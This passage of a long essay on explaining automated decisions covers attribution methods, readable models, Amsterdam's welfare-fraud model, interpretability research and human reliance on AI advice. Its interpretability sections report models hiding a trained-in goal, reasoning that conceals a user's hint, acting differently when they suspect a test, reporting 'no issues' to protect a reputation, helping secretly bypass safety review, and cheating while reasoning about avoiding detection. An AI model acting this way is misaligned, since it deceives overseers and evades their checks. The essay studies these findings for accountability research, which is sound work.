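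Averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it ranks interchangeable inputs as tied. Caraker and colleagues warn that the reason given on an American refusal notice could depend on chance. However, their main theorem is about rankings for a whole model, whereas a notice concerns one person, so the theorem doesn't show how often real notices would change.

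### The case for a model people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is better to stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. In a widely cited 2019 article, she argued that any post-hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could be used in its place.

This applies more clearly to LIME, which approximates the model, than to SHAP, whose contributions add up exactly. SHAP's figures can be right and still mislead an applicant, as with the two lenders and the fifth year. Lundberg and Lee start from much the same idea as Rudin when they write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

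A scorecard is the most familiar kind of readable model. Our lender's formula becomes one if we multiply everything by ten, and a small change makes it more flexible:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Income | 4 for every 10 thousand |
| Years in the job | 5 for each year, up to four years |
| Debt | minus 1 for every thousand |
| Needed for a loan | 30 |

The refused applicant gets 16 + 10 − 10 = 16 points. The four-year limit makes this an additive model rather than a plain weighted sum. Each input has its own curve, which can have any shape, and the score is the total of the values read off the curves. If the second lender in the earlier example had published its curve for years in the job, applicants would have seen it turn downwards after the third year.

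Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a lender need not give up accuracy to get a model like this if the columns in its data already mean something, such as income, age or number of convictions. The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, the secret pre-trial detention algorithm. Rudin and colleagues developed a method that finds short lists of rules, and applied it to records from Florida. The list it produced predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or have more than three earlier offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on those records. Anyone who reads the list can also see that it treats young men and young women differently, and can object to that.

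One successful list does not show that a good readable model always exists. Rudin argues more generally that the many models that fit the same data almost equally well probably include a simple one. This is plausible, but finding the simple model can take more skill and computation than training a black box, and a company that sells its model as a trade secret has little reason to look for one.

Requiring deployers to justify their choice may not be enough to change that. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to imagine choosing a system for an organisation, where they had to give up either some accuracy or some transparency. Those who would have to justify their decision chose no differently from those who would not. People favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring,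 finance or law. The choices were hypothetical, and the experiment forced a trade-off that Rudin thinks is often unnecessary.

The argument for readable models is much weaker for images and language. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so a doctor would learn nothing about an eye photograph from a list of points for each pixel. Rudin has worked on image models that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. People can look at the matched parts, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Simple models also stop being readable when they get too big. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of inputs. No scorecard can summarise a letter or hold a conversation, so a company that needs those abilities has no readable substitute for a language model. If a lender used a language model to rate applicants' letters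 and added the rating to its scorecard, the formula would still be readable, but one of its inputs would be opaque.

A readable model doesn't determine a single main reason for a decision either. Our lender's formula is simple, yet two calculations based on it gave different main reasons for the same refusal. The simplicity helps only applicants who have the formula, since they can do both calculations themselves, or ignore them and work out how to reach 3. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where the two sides had opposing interests.

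### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tested a readable model, Smart Check, on welfare applicants, who had a great deal to lose. It scored applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation, a first screening that caseworkers normally did. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, although a flag did not mean refusal. In an earlier scandal, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles.

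Amsterdam gave journalists documents, code and several versions of Smart Check, its welfare fraud model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the newsroom's analysis, part of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of additive model. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background.

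The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. The city therefore tested a first version on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, and compared how it treated different groups. The answer depended on the question:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
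| What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among those who needed no investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among those it flagged, what share needed no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three questions and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. When groups differ in how many applications need investigating, no adjustment can make all of these figures equal across groups. The city chose the second question because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

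Amsterdam then retrained the model. Among past cases that had needed investigation, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among cases that had not. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints the MIT Technology Review story, reports that the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

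The results did not last when the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, a bias the city had not checked for.

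Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the training data, in which more than half of the past cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold above 0.56. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that an algorithm with such bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

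Smart Check's readability did not prevent any of this or reveal the problem. Someone could have studied all 15 curves without learning that the model would wrongly flag more women, since gender was not an input and the effect depended on who applied. The city found the problem by counting mistakes in each group, which it could also have done with a black box. A black box might have failed in the same way, so this is not an argument for using one. But it suggests that a readable model is a poor substitute for testing how a system affects people.

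Making the model readable also didn't settle whether the city should have built it at all. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients, persuaded officials to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But in March 2022 it asked them to abandon the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The officials went ahead, but the city later cancelled the experiment. One of the project's data scientists complained that cancelling it was "a bit like no decision", because the city returned to its caseworkers, whose own screening it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

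### Proof that the stated model was used

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent the city their tests and the city sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have returned false numbers, though it saw no sign of this. Applicants have to trust a lender in the same way. A lender can publish a fair scorecard and use a different one, or explain a model that it did not apply, as the court in Vienna suspected in the phone contract case. A court with access to the files can check, but few applicants' cases reach one.

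A lender can use cryptography to show which model it used without revealing the files. It first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The lender cannot later find different weights that match the code. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced this score from this application without revealing the weights. If the lender used another model, the proof will almost certainly fail.

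The same technique can prove that a lender calculated a LIME explanation correctly from the committed model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) designed *ExpProof* to do this, partly as an answer to Bordt and colleagues. For small neural networks, each proof took up to about a minute and a half to produce and a fraction of a second to check, which is fast enough for a mortgage decision. Proofs for large models take longer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a conversation but might be acceptable for a decision about someone's benefits.

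These proofs would stop a lender from switching models or baselines between applicants. If the law also specified the baseline, the lender would lose most of its freedom to pick a convenient reason. But a proof doesn't show that the committed model is fair or that its inputs are accurate. When the credit agency reported a debt of 15 instead of 5, a valid proof would have confirmed that the lender applied its formula correctly, even though the refusal was based on the wrong figure.

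## What do a language model's inner workings and stated reasons reveal?

A lender that uses a language model to rate applicants' letters has no scorecard to publish and no short formula for a court to check. It could instead offer researchers' findings about the calculations inside the network, or the reasons the model writes for its ratings.

Two well-known research teams in mechanistic interpretability, the study of those inner calculations, have changed their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. Anthropic's team used to focus on understanding networks completely, but now puts more effort into work that could improve safety within 18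 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

### Do the tools help anyone predict a model?

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. People can't read these directly, so researchers have built tools that describe them in words. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three such tools help predict what a model will do, as a good explanation should.

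The researchers first looked for unexpected behaviour, mostly in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain a program with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts when the researchers' software renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

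Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the study's two main models, and systems from OpenAI and Google did no better with them. The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom connected the two. One tool explicitly described a cause and its effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

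The same tools had done well in earlier tests, in which an auditor had to find an odd behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. They may not do as well on behaviour that nobody trained in deliberately. The new test let the predictor read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore doesn't cover circuit tracing, which relies on changing activations to check its explanations.

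### From activations to a circuit

Circuit tracing starts with features, which are directions in the activations that track concepts, such as Texas. As a simplified example with short lists, suppose an activation is (2, 1, 5) and the direction for Texas is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0, which measures how strongly the feature is active.

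In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, using a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). A single neuron, the basic unit of a network, often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate much of the original's calculation with 30 million features, few of which are active on any one text. They labelled each feature by reading passages that activated it.

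The next step is to work out how the features affect one another. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to a model's written reasoning, describes the calculation for a single link:

influence of feature s on feature t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is how active the first feature is, and wₛₜ is how strongly the replacement model passes that activity on to the second. If the Texas feature has an activity of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3 towards a feature that favours the word "Austin", it contributes 0.6 to that feature. An attribution graph maps all these links. Researchers remove the weak links and group features with related meanings to produce a proposed circuit for that one output.

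In Lindsey and colleagues' simplest example, the model correctly completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin", so the model did not rely only on an answer memorised from a similar sentence. The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that worked alongside the two-step route.

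So far this described only the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original by suppressing one group of features at a time. Without the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell and the model named other state capitals. Without the features for capitals, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas sentence with the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain unless the model had been using something like "Texas" as an intermediate step.

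### What circuit tracing leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even in the successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original, so the graphs include "error nodes", which represent the difference between the two and which nobody can interpret.

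The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Attention is the part of the network that moves information from one word to another, so a graph can show that a word in the prompt influenced the answer without showing why the model used that word. For an applicant whose letter mentioned an illness, the most important question could be why the model used that detail.

A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand a graph, and longer to check it. According to *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), all earlier circuit tracing depended on people interpreting each feature by hand, without a fixed procedure. The ADAG software automatically groups the features and describes them, and it scores each description by how well another language model can use it to simulate the features. In a small open model, it found a group of features responsible for harmful advice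 the model gave in response to a manipulative prompt. A fixed procedure would make it easier for a second team to repeat an analysis, which matters if courts are ever to rely on such analyses.

Researchers at the company Goodfire question whether the replacement model is needed. It is usually used because individual neurons seem to respond to mixtures of unrelated things, like a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) offers the working hypothesis that much of this mixing came from fixable faults in older networks and from weak tools. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested neurons in a recent language model, Qwen3.6-35B. They wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to distinguish passages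 that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text is an easy comparison because even a description as broad as "legal language" would rule most of it out. But if the finding holds for other models, researchers could study the original network, which would remove one imperfect copy from the analysis. They would still have to work out the way many thousands of neurons combined to produce an applicant's rating.

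### The search for a hidden goal

An auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues studied this problem by training a model to have a hidden goal. They gave it documents about a fictional study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study reported that reward models had strange preferences, such as for recipes that include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to satisfy others that the training had never rewarded, for example by adding an extra verse about the task at the end of a poem.

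Four teams searched for the goal without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal, using feature-based tools, probing conversations and searches through the data. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. A regulator or journalist who has only the public version of a chatbot is in much the same position as the fourth.

Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the goal worked and found that it had become part of how the model behaved in any conversation. A feature for the reward models' preferences was active in all 100 of the short chat conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the chat format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to about 12%.

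Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the tools that won the original exercise worked by leading auditors to the suspicious training data. Such data may be rare, or an unwanted behavior may not come from any particular document. Anthropic therefore tried a method that does not need access to the model's training data, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match, so the text has to carry much of the information in the activation.

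With this method, automated auditors identified the hidden goal in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed in most attempts, even though the goal affected dozens of the model's behaviours.

The method has also raised doubts about ordinary safety tests. Anthropic applied it to newer models in the blackmail test, which Salvaggio had criticised for the testers' part in the result. In some runs where the model did not threaten anyone, the text read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model expressed no such suspicion in its own output. The researchers found similar signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during programming and on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of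 real conversations. If a model behaves well partly because the situation resembles a test, a regulator can learn less from its score about how it will behave for customers.

But the descriptions can be wrong. One reported that a conversation contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Anyone with the transcript can catch this mistake, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods. The method succeeded at finding a planted goal, but it was also one of the three tools Karvonen and colleagues used, and that success did not carry over to everyday behaviour.

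### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model how it reached an answer is far easier than tracing its circuits, but its explanation can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, it answered 95 and said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. The researchers traced the circuit and found that one path estimated the sum at about 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and the two combined to give 95. The model had learned to explain addition from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

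An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output, and this one is unfaithful. The error is harmless here because the answer is right and the school method would also produce it. A false explanation is more serious when it hides an improper influence. In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine. Its written working gave the cosine as 0.8, but the circuit showed that it had got this value by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the working changed to match.

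Most current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers usually test its faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, for instance by attributing that answer to an expert. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

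faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

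These figures depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young earlier applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but large enough to make close rankings unreliable.

Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

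Even imperfect stated reasoning can help someone monitor a model for problems. In Cornish and Rogers's logic-puzzle study, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor that mainly needs to catch harmful influences could do well with such a model, but an applicant who wants to know what helped another person's letter would learn almost nothing.

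It is also unclear how much tests with planted hints reveal about ordinary use, where nobody knows the cause of an answer in advance. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They had more success training models on thousands of edits like the renamed inputs. These models got better at predicting which edits would change their own answers, even in kinds of conversation they had not trained on. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

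A model's written reasoning may become less informative as models improve, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps can leave a decisive step out of what it writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

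### Reasons that change with an instruction

A deployer can also change the reasons a model gives, deliberately or by accident. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways this can happen, through fine-tuning and through the system prompt. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a deployer writes and users usually don't see.

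They fine-tuned three fairly small models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, taken from a public dataset that draws on Reddit forums. One version of each model learned the original rules, and another learned reversed rules that GPT-5 mini wrote for the study. The models then faced 100 variations of two dilemmas. In one, an assistant discovers a secret its user is keeping from a partner. In the other, an administrator finds that favouritism decided an appointment. Each model had to choose whether to conceal or reveal the information and say why.

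Two researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them. The unmodified LLaMA model cited rules or professional boundaries in 40% of its sampled reasons and moral principles in 40%. After fine-tuning on the reversed rules, it cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, in 85%. In one case where executives had interfered in a decision, the fine-tuned model chose to report that the investigation had found no issues, "to maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage".

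The system prompt had at least as strong an effect. When it told the model to be honest and fair, every version of LLaMA gave moral reasons, including the one that had learned the reversed rules. When it told the unmodified model to break the norms, 85% of the model's reasons were self-interested. Each combination of model version and prompt had only about 20 responses, so 85% is about 17 responses.

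The other models broadly followed the same pattern, but Qwen still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time after training on the reversed rules. Pixtral turned to self-interest in about 65% of cases, but many of its responses made no sense. The reversed examples were more than twice as long as the originals and all came from one AI model, so their style may account for part of the effect.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that these written reasons can serve as evidence even if they don't describe what happened inside the network. Following Bovens, they think a forum judges the account an actor gives, not the hidden process behind it. They treat the model as a "proxy actor" whose account helps investigators trace responsibility to the people who chose the data, fine-tuned the model or wrote the prompt. They do not claim that the model is responsible itself. In their dilemmas, two models could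 both keep a secret, one citing confidentiality and the other its reputation, and an auditor could tell them apart only by their reasons.

The comparison with a human actor is weaker than it looks. A forum can accept an official's stated reasons partly because it can question the official, check the answers against other evidence and impose a penalty for lying. Penalties don't deter a language model, and one line in its instructions can make it give principled reasons instead of self-interested ones. Its stated reasons are useful evidence about the data and the prompt, which is how Nguyen and colleagues mostly use them. They need a separate test before they can serve as evidence of why a particular applicant got a low rating.

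### Who could act on these accounts

An account of a model's internal workings is most useful to its developers. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, Anthropic's researchers used text descriptions of its activations to find the training data responsible. They could then correct the cause, a form of control that no user had. A lender that rents a model from another company usually can't inspect its activations, and a loan applicant certainly can't.

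Lenders and users can still change the text and run the model again. If the model's stated reason for a low rating is that the letter was vague about future plans, the lender can add a clear plan, repeat the rating 30 times and see whether it rises. The lender can then remove the mention of an illness and repeat the test. Karvonen and colleagues' software runs a series of such experiments for one or two dollars. In one conversation, a model helped to secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the software traced this to a line in the system prompt that called for the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". That line is a better lead for a regulator than a map of features, because a person wrote it and can be held responsible for it.

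A court could order a lender to keep the model's stated reasons, the system prompt and the exact version of the model, so an expert can repeat these tests. It could also require the lender to adopt a stated reason as its own before using it to refuse anyone. The lender would then have to defend the reason under questioning and could not later dismiss it as the software's output.

Accounts of internal workings are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic published code for its text-description method and versions for several open models, so independent researchers can test the method on those models. To test it on a closed model, they need the developer to provide the activations. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and to explain the causes to the public. Those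 investigations are valuable, but a company investigating its own product has an interest in what it finds, so outside evaluators need their own access to check the findings.

Some researchers believe that safe control will require understanding models' inner workings. Amodei hopes for an instrument like an MRI scanner for this reason, and Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the gaps in their knowledge were "still unacceptably large" for anyone to guarantee control of powerful models. The argument is strongest for models that can do harm without writing down a plan, because a developer who reads only the output may see nothing wrong until the model acts.

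For accountability, Kroll would instead ask what a system is for and how its makers tested it, and Gillis and Simons would ask for the commercial aims and design choices behind it. The model with the hidden goal is evidence for their view. Its circuits show how the goal led to an extra verse in a poem, but not that Marks and colleagues chose the false documents, rewarded the biased answers and penalised any mention of them. An investigator would learn about those choices from the training records and the people involved. The same is true of a lender's decision to rate letters with a language model.

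But blame also depends on what people knew, and research on a model's internals can add to what they know. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, text descriptions of its internals showed reasoning about how to avoid detection. A developer with such a finding can no longer tell a regulator that the behaviour was unforeseeable, and the regulator can ask what the developer did before releasing the model. A search that finds no problem is a weak defence. Lindsey and colleagues say that it would be only slight evidence of a model's safety, because their method could easily have missed one.

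## Do explanations help people who must approve or overrule a system?

A lender that uses a language model to rate applicants' letters can have a loan officer approve each rating before it counts. Many rules on automated decisions rely on such a reviewer to catch the system's mistakes. In many experiments, explanations have mostly helped reviewers less than hoped, even though seeing why a letter scored badly should make it easier to tell when the score is wrong.

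### Helpful and harmful changes of mind

Reviewers rely on a system appropriately when they follow its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. The share of recommendations they accept is therefore a poor measure of how well they review. Researchers can measure appropriate reliance by asking reviewers for one judgement before they see the advice and another afterwards.

| First judgement | System's advice | Final decision | Result |
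|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful adoption |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful adoption |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Reviewer ignored good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Reviewer resisted bad advice |

If the loan officer and the system make the same mistake, the review changes nothing. Harmful adoptions are a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. People can also rely on a system too little, as in the hotel-review experiment Buijsman cites.

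In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of adoption. With advice from an AI system, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half also saw a SHAP explanation of how each car's features affected the result. The system was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make its advice wrong half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the system seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

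On average, participants made about 1.0 harmful adoptions and 0.6 helpful ones. Those who saw explanations found the system more transparent, and perceived transparency was linked to harmful adoptions in three ways. The figures below are path coefficients, which estimate how strongly two measures are related with the others in the model held constant.

| Link between perceived transparency and harmful adoptions | Coefficient |
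|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the system's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through holding the system responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

By itself, finding the system transparent was associated with fewer harmful adoptions. But people who found it transparent also trusted it more and felt it bore more of the responsibility, and these were both associated with more harmful adoptions, which together outweighed the benefit. The total association was almost the same for helpful adoptions, at 0.174, although none of the separate links was statistically significant. People who found the system transparent therefore tended to follow it more, whether it was right or wrong.

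This is weaker evidence about explanations themselves. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful adoptions was only 0.105, which with 200 people could easily be due to chance. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility, and did this after the tasks, so someone who had often followed the advice might have reported more trust to be consistent.

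*The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on responsibility more directly, in a larger experiment. In it, 557 students imagined making business decisions with an AI recommendation. Half saw a brief statement and half saw six to eight points of reasoning. The students rated how far each decision felt like their own, including whether they would be personally responsible for the consequences. The average was 3.73 out of 5 with the detailed reasoning and 3.84 with the brief statement. A separate measure of responsibility at the end showed no significant difference. Detailed explanations may slightly weaken people's sense of owning a decision, but the experiment did not test whether they lead to worse decisions.

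### Reviewers who are worse than the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI advice did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Neither adding an explanation nor showing how confident the system was made a significant difference.

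Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, a system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% on the reviews alone and 69% with the system, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

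This is a problem for rules that rely on human review. A lender often buys a system because it predicts repayment better than its loan officers do, but when the system is better, the officers' corrections tend to lower accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a reviewer could still be worth having if they catch rare but very serious mistakes. Most of the experiments measured average performance, so they provide little evidence of how often reviewers catch such mistakes.

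### When people can see the whole formula

Earlier research had cast doubt on the idea that a readable model is easier to correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone got the same predictions. Some participants also saw the model's formula, with either two or eight inputs, while others saw the model as a black box.

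Participants who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screens.

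Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

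### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which are easier to follow than a formula but can make a wrong answer sound convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but this finding comes from only three explanations.

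*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people do better when the model's explanation also includes arguments against its answer. The study used science and mathematics exam questions that were too hard for most participants, and half of the model's answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
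|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the written reasoning increased acceptance of right answers without increasing acceptance of wrong ones. Participants who saw it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments for and against. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

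More worryingly, participants' feeling that they understood the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they said the written reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that 60% of those answers were right. Participants who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. Participants with explanations accepted 89.2% of the right answers and corrected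 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for those without.

The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then again after seeing the system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the system's answer, and 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

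Even the good result on logic questions might not carry over to a more accurate system. The share of correct decisions after a review is

a × k + (1 − a) × c

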